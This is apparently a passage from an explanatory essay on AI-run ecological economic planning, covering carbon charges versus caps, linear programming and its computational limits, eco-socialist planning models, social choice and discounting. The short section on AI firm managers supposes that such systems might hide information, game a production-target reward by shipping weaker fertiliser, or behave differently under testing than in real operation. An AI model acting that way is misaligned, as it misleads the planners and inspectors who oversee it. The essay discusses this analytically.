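The order in which people see the numbers may also matter, because people tend to judge later figures against the first one, which psychologists call "anchoring". A buyer who sees €40 and then a €30 charge may react more strongly than one who sees only €70. With subsidies, people may give up on a worthwhile deal because they don't expect Max to lower the price.

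The market price may also be wrong before Max adjusts it. Suppose a seller knows that a boiler often breaks down but the buyer doesn't. The buyer may then pay too much, and adding the correct carbon charge to that price still gives the wrong total. To correct the price, Max has to investigate the boiler itself, which requires some of the data that Pigovian Max was supposed to do without. Parson accepts that Max may sometimes have to check market prices by recalculating them, as Price Max would. He also assumes that prices remain broadly reliable once people know that Max is using them. This sets aside Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target.

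### Setting the limit first

Parson briefly describes a precautionary version of Max for cases where scientists are unsure how the environment will respond. It starts with a fixed limit on an environmental burden, such as nitrogen in a river basin. The limit could come from a political process, or Max could derive it from scientific evidence and a chosen degree of caution. Max then sets charges that keep the burden within the limit at the lowest cost.

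This version fits planetary boundaries best. As with any cap, Max only has to find the limit's shadow price and charge it, without putting a price on the damage.

Suppose a buyer and seller agree on €40 for a product whose manufacture emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Max adds a charge of €15 a tonne, or €30, so the buyer pays €70. Making a cleaner version emits only 1 tonne, but it sells for €58, or €73 with the charge, so the buyer chooses the dirtier one.

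Now suppose that the country has a limit of 100 million tonnes a year but is emitting 110 million. Without any charge it would emit 140 million, so each euro of the charge has cut emissions by about 2 million tonnes. If further increases have the same effect, Max can calculate the new charge:

new charge = €15 + (10 million ÷ 2 million) = €20 a tonne.

The dirtier product now costs €80 and the cleaner one €78, so the buyer switches. The calculation assumes that emissions fall in a straight line as the charge rises. *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes* (2025) includes a model in which expected emissions fall this way. In practice, firms may make the cheapest cuts first, in which case Max would have to raise the charge further.

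Raising the charge also doesn't remove the extra 10 million tonnes from the atmosphere. If the limit is part of a budget covering several years, Max has to make up for the excess. To bring emissions down to 90 million tonnes the next year, it would need a charge of €25, and the dirtier product would cost €90. Parson suggests phasing in large charges slowly to avoid disrupting the economy, but a slow start uses up more of the budget and requires deeper cuts later.

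### When a cap is safer than a charge

A government could instead cap emissions. This fixes the total but leaves the cost uncertain, while a fixed charge does the reverse. Weitzman asked which works better when the government doesn't know all the costs and benefits.

His answer depends on how quickly costs and benefits change as firms cut pollution. Let *C″* be the rate at which the cost of cutting another tonne rises, and *B″* the rate at which the benefit of cutting another tonne changes. *B″* is negative because each further cut usually brings less benefit than the one before. Let σ² measure the government's uncertainty about the cost of cutting another tonne. The expected advantage of a charge over a cap is then approximately

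Δ = σ²(*B″* + *C″*) / 2*C″*².

The charge does better than the cap when Δ is positive, which happens if costs change faster than benefits. If benefits change faster, Δ is negative and the cap does better.

In the example above, the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by €0.50 with each million tonnes cut, so *C″* is 0.5. Suppose the government's estimate of that cost is typically wrong by €6, which makes σ² equal to 36. With a fixed charge, emissions would then typically be 12 million tonnes above or below the target. The charge would save an average of €36 million compared with a cap, because firms would cut more when cutting is cheap and less when it is expensive.

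But uncertain emissions also have a cost, because emitting 12 million tonnes too many does more harm than emitting 12 million too few prevents. If *B″* is −0.1, this cost is about €7 million, so the charge is still better than the cap by €29 million. If *B″* is −2, the cost is €144 million and the cap is better by €108 million.

The larger figure could apply near a tipping point, where a little more pressure pushes a natural system into a very different state. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. He also noted that charges can fail disastrously in more situations than caps, so cautious planners may prefer caps when they are unsure how steep the curves are.

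This argument is strongest when people know roughly where the tipping point is. If it could be anywhere within a wide range, the expected harm rises more gradually and the formula gives less support to a cap. The formula is also based only on average outcomes, so people who particularly want to avoid a catastrophe might still choose a cap and set it well below the range where the tipping point might be.

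Climate change is a difficult case because carbon dioxide accumulates. One year's emissions are small compared with what is already in the atmosphere, so going slightly over an annual target barely changes the harm from each extra tonne. For this reason, Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a charge on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefit of a cap. Karp and Traeger challenge this conclusion in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*. They argue that comparing the slopes of the two curves misses one of the effects of a new technology. The technology changes the cost of cutting emissions for many years, but it also changes how much pollution builds up, and therefore how much harm a tonne emitted today will do.

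A charge can also account for tipping points, but the right amount is hard to estimate. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) finds that including the risk of tipping always increases the estimated harm from emissions. Under its most pessimistic assumptions about tipping, the estimate is $568 per ton of carbon (about $155 per ton of carbon dioxide). Assuming people are more averse to risk raises it to $817 (about $223 per ton of carbon dioxide).

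### Charges that adjust and permits that trade

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman treated the charge unfairly by fixing it at a single rate. A government could instead set a rate that rises as pollution becomes more harmful. Kaplow and Shavell show that for a single polluter, a charge that follows expected harm does better than a cap, even if nobody knows the exact harm. Near a tipping point, the rate would rise so steeply that the charge would work much like a cap.

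With many polluters, the right rate depends on their total emissions, which no firm knows when it makes its decisions. Max could help by monitoring emissions and updating the rate continuously. Weitzman wrote that the difference between charges and caps disappears if planners can keep adjusting and producers respond instantly. An AI system might be able to keep adjusting the rate, but a cement company can't replace its kilns instantly. A large company might also change its emissions to influence the next rate, a problem that Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge.

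Tradable permits combine a cap with a price. The government fixes total emissions, issues permits for that amount and lets firms buy and sell them. If cutting emissions is harder than expected, the permit price rises straight away, without Max having to notice an overshoot first. For a strict limit, this seems safer than Parson's precautionary version, provided the government can enforce the cap. In *Smart Cap*, Karp and Traeger propose a more flexible system in which the permit price determines how much each permit allows a firm to emit. That would suit a planner who wants to balance costs and harm, but it gives up the fixed limit.

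Permits work well for carbon dioxide because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The harm from nitrogen depends on where it is released. If farmers along two rivers can trade permits freely, most of the pollution may end up in one river. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that separate fixed limits can be better in such cases.

A lack of data can also favour limits on individual users. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows the average harm from a product but not whether the people who want it most do more or less harm than others. A regulator who wants the best result in the worst case achieves it by capping how much each person may use, even though more complicated charges are available. Max might avoid this problem by measuring the harm from each farm and charging accordingly, but a planner without such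 measurements would have a better case for caps.

Fisheries show that a quantity limit is not always the safer choice. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe a later study in which Weitzman compared quotas with taxes on the catch when nobody knows how many young fish will join the stock. If there are fewer fish than expected, a quota may let fishers catch too many. With a tax, fishers stop earlier because scarce fish cost more to catch, so more fish survive.

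### If AI systems ran the firms

Parson rejects Quantity Max because human managers have their own interests and private information. AI managers might instead be parts of Max, with the same goal and no private information, in which case his main objection would largely disappear. The economy would then resemble one enormous company. Weitzman observed that companies rarely use prices to allocate resources internally, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and given it up. But those companies, like the café chain, had outside prices to guide them.

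The objection remains if each firm has its own AI manager. Parson points out that such a system might aim to enrich its firm, please its shareholders or look after its workers, and its judgement of what is good for society might differ from Max's. It could also hide information more skilfully than a human manager. If its training rewarded it for meeting a production target, it might learn to ship weaker fertiliser even if it had no goal of enriching itself. But inspectors could copy an AI manager and test it on thousands of invented situations, which they can't do with a person. The tests would be useful only if it behaved the same way when running the real plant.

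These firms would also still employ people. A technician might exaggerate how long a repair takes, and the AI manager would pass the wrong estimate on to Max in good faith. New processes would still have unpredictable costs. Prices would still help firms adapt to such surprises for ordinary goods, but direct instructions may work better for parts that have to fit together. Weitzman gives the example of a shortage of specialised ball bearings, which can leave machines and materials idle along the production line.

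An ecological planner doesn't need to use the same method for everything. It could cap the total nitrogen entering a river without telling any fertiliser plant how much to make. Parson's case against Quantity Max applies to running every firm by instruction, and his own precautionary version starts from a fixed quantity.

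## Computation: writing the plan as a problem and solving it

Parson gave Max unlimited computing power, so he could ignore how long its calculations would take. A real planner must put its problem into a form a computer can solve and get the answer before it goes out of date. Most proposals use linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the score and all the limits are sums of quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number.

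The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed the method in the late 1930s, after engineers at a plywood factory asked him for help. According to Pendergrass and Vettese's *Planning An Eco-Socialist Utopia*, the factory's machines worked at different speeds, and the engineers wanted to divide the work among them to make as much plywood as possible in a particular mix. Conventional methods would have needed more than a million equations. Kantorovich found a way to solve the problem in an afternoon with pen and paper, and soon began to think about applying it to the whole economy.

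### A worked example

Suppose a small economy makes only bricks and timber. Each batch of bricks adds 3 points to the score and each batch of timber adds 2. Either takes one unit of labour, and there are 100 units to go round. A batch of bricks emits two units of carbon and a batch of timber emits one, with a limit of 150. People also need at least 20 batches of each to keep their homes in repair. If *x* is the number of batches of bricks and *y* the number of batches of timber, the problem is to

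maximise 3*x* + 2*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 100 (labour), 2*x* + *y* ≤ 150 (carbon), *x* ≥ 20 and *y* ≥ 20.

Without the carbon limit, the planner would make as many bricks as it could, because they score more than timber for the same labour. It would make 80 batches of bricks and the minimum 20 of timber, for a score of 280. But this plan would emit 180 units of carbon, which is 30 over the limit.

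The planner can cut carbon in two ways. Making one fewer batch of bricks, with nothing in its place, saves two units of carbon but loses 3 points, or 1.5 points per unit. Replacing a batch of bricks with a batch of timber saves one unit and loses only 1 point. The planner therefore makes this replacement 30 times and ends with 50 batches of each, for a score of 250.

No plan can do better than a score of 250. The score, 3*x* + 2*y*, equals (*x* + *y*) + (2*x* + *y*), which is the labour used plus the carbon emitted. Labour is limited to 100 and carbon to 150.

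The same algebra gives the shadow prices. One more unit of carbon would raise the best score by 1, and so would one more unit of labour. At these prices, the inputs for a batch of bricks (one unit of labour and two of carbon) are worth 3 and those for a batch of timber are worth 2, which is what each batch adds to the score. If the planner tightens the carbon limit to 140, it has to replace another ten batches of bricks, and the score falls by 10.

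| Carbon limit | Bricks | Timber | Score | Shadow price of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 280 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 1 |
| 140 | 40 | 60 | 240 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 2 |
| Below 60 | – | – | No plan | – |

The shadow price doubles once the limit falls below 120. Brick production is then already at its minimum, so the planner can only cut timber, which loses 2 points per unit of carbon and leaves some workers with nothing to do. Based on the shadow price at 150, lowering the limit to 100 would lose 50 points, but the actual loss is 70. A shadow price is reliable only for small changes, and staying within planetary boundaries would require large ones.

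Meeting people's minimum needs takes 20 batches of each product, which emits 60 units of carbon. If the carbon limit is below 60, no plan can meet those needs, and a faster computer won't find one. Somebody then has to raise the limit, lower the minimum or find a way to make bricks that emits less carbon.

### How the problem grows

A planner for a whole country would need a weight for each product, the available amount of each resource, and a recipe for each way of making something. Even if it could learn all the recipes and people could agree on the weights, it would still have to solve a problem with a very large number of variables.

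The statistician Cosma Shalizi tried to work out how long the calculation would take. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi 2012) starts with the economist Alec Nove's figure of 12 million different products in the Soviet Union in 1983, which counts each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 places, there are 12 billion variables. The plan also has to specify when goods are available, because food spoils and people need coats by winter. Planning by the month would bring the total to 144 billion.

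The time needed grows much faster than the number of variables. Shalizi used the best guarantee available for "interior-point" methods, then the fastest known algorithms for linear programming. For *n* variables, *m* constraints and a permitted error of ε, the number of arithmetic steps is roughly proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows along with the number of variables, *n*, the solving time grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5, so a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times longer. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Shalizi assumed it would take one second, to allow for about a decade of improvement in computers. Even at that speed, a plan with 12 billion variables would take about 1,000 years to solve.

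Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error. Calculating prices and leaving the quantities to firms, as Parson's Price Max does, doesn't help either. As far as anyone knew, finding the best prices was just as hard as finding the best plan.

A planner could save much time by splitting the economy into parts and solving each separately, but the parts compete for the same workers, steel and electricity. If each part ignores the others, their plans clash much as firms' plans do. Shalizi mentions a result by Rob Axtell in which people trading in pairs come close to an equilibrium in a time that grows only with *n*². An economy a thousand times larger would then take a million times longer, rather than 30 billion times. But this method is a market rather than a plan, and its outcome depends on who happens to trade with whom.

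### Adding up a plan and choosing one

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell are much more optimistic. In the model from their 1993 book, *Towards a New Socialism*, a central bureau calculates a detailed plan for the economy in hours of labour. *Planning for Entropy* (Akbulut, Dufour and colleagues, 2022) explains that this plan has to fit within broader plans for investment, the growth of different industries and environmental limits, and that citizens vote on the plans.

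In 1990, Cockshott described a fast way to calculate how much of each product an economy needs to make. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.2 tonnes of coal to make, a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, and people want 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal for other uses. Making those amounts uses up 5 tonnes of steel and 20 of coal, so the planner raises the targets to 105 and 70. Meeting the higher targets uses up a little more of both, so the planner raises them again to 107 and 71. After another round they are 107.1 and 71.4, and they barely change from then on. If each product needs only a limited number of others, the calculation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of products.

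Shalizi's follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), accepts that the method works but denies that it solves the planning problem. The method assumes that somebody has already decided how much of everything people should have, and that there is only one way to make each thing. A planner can use it to add up the steel and coal that a plan requires, but not to choose between making ammonia from natural gas and making it from water and electricity. Kantorovich needed linear programming because he had to choose between production methods. Shalizi concludes that adding up is one step in planning, which a planner would have to repeat many times.

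Jan Philipp Dapprich, who works in the same tradition as Cockshott and Cottrell, cites a newer algorithm that could find an optimal plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. Whether this answers Shalizi depends mainly on how the solving time grows with the size of the problem. A problem with 12 billion variables is 60 times larger. It would take 22 hours if the time grows in proportion to size, which is fast enough for most planning, but about 70 years if the time grows as size to the power of 3.5.

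The 3.5 comes from an upper bound for one family of methods on the hardest problems, so real problems may be easier. Newer solvers, such as Google's PDLP, instead take many quick steps, each of which mainly multiplies the table of recipes by a list of numbers, as in the steel and coal calculation. The work per step therefore grows with the number of nonzero entries in the table, and graphics processors can do many parts of it at once. But the number of steps varies widely between problems, so a solver that does well on shipping or electricity schedules might struggle with a national economy. Shalizi's 1,000 years is more useful as an illustration of how quickly planning problems can grow than as a forecast for today's computers.

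Shalizi also says that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle", and that planners can solve a wider range of problems as computers improve. He does not apply his argument to governments that intervene in markets or run public services. A planner that capped a dozen pollutants and left the rest to firms would have a far smaller problem to solve than one that decided how many coats to send to each city.

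### What a linear model leaves out

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth batch of bricks takes the same labour and fuel as the first. If bricks become harder to make as output grows, perhaps because the best clay runs out, the problem is no longer linear, but interior-point methods can still solve it with somewhat more computation. The problem is much harder to solve when goods take less labour and fuel per unit as output grows, as many do.

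Heating a kiln might take ten units of labour, however many bricks go into it. A linear model can only spread that labour over a full load, so it would count one unit for a tenth of a load, when a real brickworks needs all ten to fire any bricks at all. With 50 kilns that can each be on or off, there are more than 1,000 trillion combinations. Good software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method is fast for every problem of this kind. Railways, hospitals and power lines are also all-or-nothing, as are many of the investments in a move to clean energy.

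Planners can partly address the problem by listing small and large kilns as separate methods. But Dapprich points out that a linear model still lets the planner run the large kiln at a tiny fraction of its capacity and get the same low unit cost.

Shadow prices also become less useful when costs fall with scale. Once a railway exists, one more passenger costs almost nothing, so a price equal to that cost would never pay for the track. The planner has to compare how the whole country would do with and without the railway.

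Uncertainty is easier to handle when the errors are unintentional. If the input amounts in the recipes are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the planner can look for a plan that does well on average, although it may still go badly wrong in a particular year. Shalizi notes that mathematics offers no similar remedy when managers exaggerate how much coal they need.

The problem doesn't include new products. A planner that used only the products and recipes in this year's records to plan for 2030 would produce an optimised version of this year's economy.

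### Planning again every night

Production methods change, machines break and people change their minds, so a plan calculated once a year will be out of date for much of it. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes recalculating every night. Factories would report their stocks and the inputs they need to produce different amounts, and people would report what they expect to consume. All quantities would stay in physical units, as Neurath wanted. The scheme covers basic goods such as food, electricity and health care, while markets would still provide scarce goods and many new ones.

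Factories report the inputs they would need at several levels of output, rather than one fixed recipe. A dairy might report how much milk it needs for one, two or three tonnes of cheese, and a program would fit a curve to the answers. The planner calculates targets, looks up the recipes that apply at those levels of output, and recalculates until the targets stop changing. Samothrakis notes that this method is certain to find the best answer only if the curves are well behaved, so economies of scale remain a problem.

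Each group of people has a consumption profile, which lists the goods it should receive. Samothrakis scores a plan's "humanity" by its worst result, which is roughly the smallest share of the intended amount that any group gets of any good. If everyone has enough bread but one group gets only 60% of its intended heating, the plan scores 60%. For pollution, the planner instead adds up all the damage over time.

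Samothrakis solved the basic equations for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. The test used invented data, with 200 consumption profiles and each good needing between 500 and 2,000 others. Like Cockshott's steel and coal calculation, these equations add up what a plan requires. The test shows that a computer can do this quickly, but not that it could choose among all the possible ways of producing 55,000 goods in the same time.

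A second simulation concerns an imaginary village of 1,300 people that starts out too poor to meet its targets. Each day the villagers consume part of what they make and invest the rest. Without losses, investment makes production grow rapidly. Samothrakis then made part of the stock disappear at random. Villages that invested little collapsed and never recovered, a danger that did not appear in the version without losses. A planner that optimises for average conditions could similarly overlook the danger of keeping too little grain in reserve or too few spare power stations.

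Samothrakis describes the planner in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward, but the planner solves equations rather than learning from experience. It also relies on everyone having an interest in cooperating, and Parson's argument about managers gives reason to doubt that they do.

### Adding ecological limits

The brick and timber economy shows why hours of labour are a poor basis for prices in an ecological plan. Both products take the same labour, so pricing them by labour would make them cost the same, although bricks emit twice as much carbon. Their shadow prices differ, at 3 for bricks and 2 for timber.

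Cockshott and Cottrell considered this problem in 1993, but thought that how people spend their lives mattered more than any single natural resource, and left environmental questions to science and politics. Dapprich wants the planner to use opportunity costs, what society gives up by making one more unit of a product. He measures them in a chosen reference good, such as tonnes of corn, and calculates them by linear programming, so scarce land or a limit on emissions affects the result.

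Dapprich compared opportunity costs with labour values in simulations of very small economies, where artificial consumers bought goods and the planner adjusted its targets to what they bought. In some circumstances, the planner put more emphasis on environmentally friendly production when it used opportunity costs. Dapprich warns that valuing every product could require a separate optimisation for each. At 22 minutes each, 200 million products would take more than 8,000 years. This may be a weakness of his procedure rather than of planning, because solving one linear programme normally gives the shadow prices of all its constraints.

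Pendergrass and Vettese built a planning model for the whole world. In their book *Half-Earth Socialism* (2022), an imaginary agency called Gosplant draws up plans for 10 billion people, and a global parliament chooses between them. Hasan lists the main limits in *How to Build a Utopia*. Half the Earth's land goes to nature. Each year, farmers may use 62 million tonnes of nitrogen and 6.2 million tonnes of phosphate (Pendergrass and Vettese write "phosphorus" in their essay, which is a different measure), and people may consume 4 petalitres of fresh water. An equal share per person would be about 6 kilograms of nitrogen a year and about 1,100 litres of water a day for all purposes, including farming.

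Diet matters a great deal under limits like these. Hasan reports that a mostly omnivorous diet requires 1.08 hectares of land per person with today's methods. For 10 billion people, that is 10.8 billion hectares, more than all the habitable land on Earth. A vegan diet requires 0.13 hectares per person. Pendergrass and Vettese also set a carbon allowance of 1.8 tons per person per year to keep warming to 2°C. An omnivorous diet alone would use 2.25 tons, and a vegan one just over 1 ton.

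In Gosplant's first scenario, a plan must supply 2,000 watts of energy per person, keep warming to 2°C or less and leave half the planet to nature, while using as little land as possible. Most transport and industry still run on fuel instead of electricity. No plan meets all these requirements, even if everyone is vegan, because growing the biofuel takes too much land. Cutting the allowance to 1,500 watts, less than a sixth of what Americans use now, makes a plan possible. Biofuel crops then cover 26% of habitable land and farms 18%, leaving 57% for nature (the figures are rounded). If everything runs on electricity, people can have the full 2,000 watts with only 1.5°C of warming, 81% of the land can go to nature, and up to 24% of people can eat meat.

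These results depend heavily on what Pendergrass and Vettese put into the model. They left out nuclear power, partly for simplicity and partly because the anti-nuclear movement helps bring about their imagined revolution. When the model finds no plan, none exists using the energy sources and technologies it includes, but one might exist using others. The model also covers a single moment and omits the decades of building needed to get there. The program runs in less than a second on a laptop, but they call it a "toy example" and say it is far too simple for real use.

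### Product passports

Gosplant treats energy and food in a few broad categories. A planner comparing two window frames would need data on individual products, some of which may come from the European Union's digital product passports. The EU intends these to record where a product comes from, what it contains, how it affects the environment and how to dispose of it. *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* suggests working out what the passports would need to include to support ecological planning across Europe.

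*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (Buchner, 2025) sketches how a planner could use the data. Each product is a list of components, and each component has its own list, down to raw materials. The planner records the labour, greenhouse gases and raw materials for each part and adds them up. Suppose a window contains 20 kilograms of glass, at 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilogram, and 4 kilograms of aluminium, at 10 kilograms per kilogram. Its parts then account for 60 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Buchner's formula leaves out assembling the window, so a working version would have to add the labour and energy used at every stage.

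Buchner then compares planning to chess. Replacing one component with another is a move, and the environmental impact of the whole economy is used to evaluate the position. The planner could search possible moves with methods like those of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. This is an untested research proposal. Search might help with all-or-nothing choices, such as which factories to build. Where producers can mix methods in any proportion, linear programming already finds the best combination without trying one move at a time.

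Passports would also leave out some of what a planner needs, because a passport describes a product that already exists. It may show that an aluminium frame has a small carbon footprint because the smelter uses hydroelectric power. But if the planner orders a million more frames and the dam has no power to spare, the extra aluminium may come from a coal-powered smelter. The planner would therefore need to know each producer's spare capacity and how its emissions change as it expands.

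### Is a solver an ecological programme?

Cockshott, Cottrell and Dapprich (2022), in *Economic Planning in an Age of Climate Crisis*, added emissions to the labour-based model. Flores (2023), in *How (Not) to Economically Plan in the Age of Climate Crisis*, largely accepts their case that planning is computable but finds little ecological programme in the book beyond "constraints in linear programming models". He objects that they reduce the ecological crisis to carbon, which is easy to count, and asks how a planner would compare a method that destroys a forest with one that pollutes a lake. He also dislikes their proposal to charge more for products with high emissions, which he regards as ordinary carbon pricing.

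Flores uses Cockshott and Cottrell's earlier book to criticise the new one. In 1993 they wrote that it was pointless to look for an economic formula to decide whether to build a dam that would flood a beautiful valley with a unique habitat, because the question was political. Akbulut and colleagues object that the 1993 model leaves environmental limits to politics without explaining how they would be set, so the experts in the planning bureau might end up setting them.

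The economist Michael Roberts is more sympathetic to the 2022 book. In *Planning and the climate*, he argues that only a global plan based on common ownership offers a chance of avoiding climate disaster. Solving the plan faster cannot settle that argument, because it is about who should own and control production.

Pendergrass and Vettese answer the criticism more directly. They describe linear programming as only a tool, and they want parliament or a referendum to choose among plans with consequences stated in hectares, watts and tonnes. Part of Flores's complaint about prices also has an answer, because the calculation in the example produced the extra charge on bricks. But that calculation used a score and a limit that somebody had already chosen, and a solver cannot calculate what those should be for the forest and the lake.

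Gosplant faces a similar choice between climate and habitat. With 1,500 watts per person and tight restrictions on fuel use, biofuel crops cover 21% of the planet's surface if the limit is 2°C of warming. Lowering the limit to 1.5°C raises this to more than 25%. The model can calculate how much more land the lower limit would require, but the parliament has to decide whether to give up that land.

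## Turning prosperity and limits into a goal a machine can follow

The planner in the brick and timber economy could choose a plan because each batch was worth a fixed number of points. Nobody assigns points in a market. Parson explains that economists who defend market outcomes avoid the need for points by assuming that what people buy shows what is good for them, and by judging outcomes by "Pareto optimality". An economy is Pareto optimal when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. An economy in which one family owns almost everything can be Pareto optimal, because any transfer to the others would leave that family worse off.

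A planner with a narrow job might need just as little. If Max only taxed pollution and corrected for market power, it would need estimates of harm but would not have to compare one person's welfare with another's. It would still have to decide who keeps the gain from each trade, but it could split the gain equally or leave buyer and seller with the shares they would have had anyway. Once Max treats a poor buyer differently from a rich one, it needs an explicit rule for which outcomes are better. A planner meant to ensure that everyone has enough needs such a rule from the start.

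### What counts as a person's good

People's choices are the easiest evidence to gather of what they want, because firms already record them. Parson thinks a liberal state should usually trust those choices, since the alternative is that somebody else decides what is good for people. But people buy things that harm them, fail to save for retirement and regret it later, and some firms make their money from these lapses. A planner that measured benefit by purchases alone would count a gambler's losses as a benefit to him.

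Parson therefore wants Max to work from people's considered interests. Each person would have an AI assistant, "Mini-Max", which would ask about her hopes and regrets and pass on to Max only what it needed for economic decisions. Max might then raise the price of her third drink of the evening and put the money towards her pension. She could still buy the drink. Parson admits that this could slide into telling people how to live. It would also be hard to check whether Mini-Max had understood her, because the higher price would change the behaviour that might have shown a mistake.

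A planner that scored needs would instead use a list of measures such as calories, floor space and distance to a clinic. It would not have to know what people regret, but it would have to allow for differences between them, since a builder needs more food than a clerk. A planner that scored reported wellbeing would not need the list. Surveys typically ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Adding up the answers assumes that a step from 3 to 4 matters as much as one from 7 to 8, and that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

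Planners could use the measures to check each other. If many people have everything on the list of needs and still say they are miserable, the list probably lacks something, such as safety or companionship.

### Adding people up

Suppose a planner has somehow found a reliable wellbeing score for each of three households and is comparing three plans.

| Plan | Household scores | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
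| A | 9, 9, 3 | 21 | 3 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 |
| C | 9, 7, 4 | 20 | 4 |

A planner that maximises the total chooses A. One that puts the worst-off household first chooses B. One that maximises the total while keeping every household at 4 or above chooses C. If that minimum were 5, it would choose B.

Parson thinks that in a liberal state the score has to be some kind of weighted sum. Equal weights are the obvious starting point, but he thinks it may be right, or even obligatory, to give the worst off more weight in an unequal society. Economists often express this with a single number, η, for aversion to inequality. An extra euro for someone with a quarter of another person's income then counts 4^η times as much. It counts the same if η is 0, four times as much if η is 1, and sixteen times as much if η is 2.

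Citizens might prefer to rank the plans themselves, without any wellbeing scores. But suppose that a town can afford a clinic, a school or a railway, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

- The first group ranks them clinic, school, railway.
- The second ranks them school, railway, clinic.
- The third ranks them railway, clinic, school.

Suppose two-thirds of a town's voters prefer a clinic to a school, two-thirds prefer the school to a railway, and two-thirds prefer the railway to the clinic. If the town votes on two options at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes. An AI system that set the order could therefore decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

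The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking always prevails. More computing power doesn't help, because the theorem is a matter of logic.

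Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between two options. With more options, majority voting still works when disagreement has a simple pattern, for example when every voter has a favourite level of spending on parks and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The theorem also does not apply to a planner that adds up wellbeing scores, since scores contain more information than rankings. That planner has to compare one person's wellbeing with another's, which Arrow's rules do not allow. So the theorem does not rule out a sensible objective function, but it means rankings alone may not be enough to produce one.

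### Weighing the future

Much of the harm from today's pollution will fall on people who are not yet born. Planners usually give later harm less weight by discounting it. At a discount rate of *r* a year, a harm *H* that occurs in *t* years counts as

*H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

A harm of 1,000 in 100 years counts as about 226 today at a discount rate of 1.5% a year, and about 8 at 5%. A planner using the lower rate would spend about 30 times as much today to prevent it.

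The standard formula for the rate, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

*r* = *p* + η*g*.

Here *p* is the discount on people's welfare just because they live later, which many philosophers think should be close to zero. *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is again aversion to inequality. If future people are richer, a euro will matter less to them, as it does to rich people today. With *p* at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth of 1%, the discount rate is 1.5%. With *p* at 1%, η at 2 and growth of 2%, it is 5%.

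When the economy is growing, voters who raise η to help today's poor also reduce the weight given to future harm. In a post-growth economy with no growth in consumption, this effect disappears and the discount rate falls to *p*. If ecological damage makes later generations poorer, the rate could be negative.

*A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* (Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues, 2023) notes that the right discount rate also depends on how well other goods can replace nature. If people in 2126 have more machines but fewer forests, each remaining forest may be worth more to them, which would offset some of the discounting.

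### A small change in the weights

Parson suggests that four numbers might come close to specifying Max's whole objective: the aversion to inequality, the discount rate, the aversion to risk, and the weight of material consumption relative to other things that make life good, such as a healthy environment. He expects the last number to be the main control on the size of the economy, and he thinks all four are simple enough for a legislature to debate.

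The effects of these numbers can be hard to predict, even when the numbers themselves are easy to understand. In the brick and timber economy, a batch of bricks scored 3 points and a batch of timber 2, and the best plan under a carbon limit of 150 was to make 50 of each. Raising the score for bricks from 3 to 3.9 does not change the best plan. Raising it from 3.9 to 4.1 changes the plan to 65 batches of bricks and 20 of timber, the minimum people need for repairs.

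| Plan | Score with bricks at 3.9 | Score with bricks at 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bricks, 50 timber | 295 | 305 |
| 65 bricks, 20 timber | 293.5 | 306.5 |

With bricks at 4.1, the new plan is better by only 1.5 points, or about half a percent, but the difference is enormous for anyone who works in timber. The brickmakers would have a strong reason to lobby for another 0.2 points. Parson warns that anyone who could skew Max's objective even slightly would gain extraordinary power. He hopes that limiting politics to a few broad numbers will make this harder, but the example suggests that small changes would still be worth fighting over.

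Real economies would usually respond less abruptly, because the fiftieth batch of timber is worth less to people than the twentieth. A planner could guard against sudden jumps by reporting every plan that scores within, say, 1% of the best one. Voters could then see that these two plans score almost the same, and that they should perhaps choose between them for other reasons.

### Three ways to write an ecological limit

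If environmental damage is only a weighted term in the score, enough extra consumption can offset any amount of it. Advocates of strong sustainability hold that gains elsewhere cannot compensate for the loss of a vital natural system, so ecological limits belong among the constraints. Sureth and colleagues describe a compromise by Barbier and Burgess, who treat the planetary boundaries as constraints but let people trade off natural resources against other goods within them.

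A planner could write a limit as a hard constraint, as a price on damage or as a maximum probability of crossing a threshold. Suppose the fish in a river will die if more than a certain amount of nitrogen enters it each year. Scientists don't know the threshold, but think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 tonnes.

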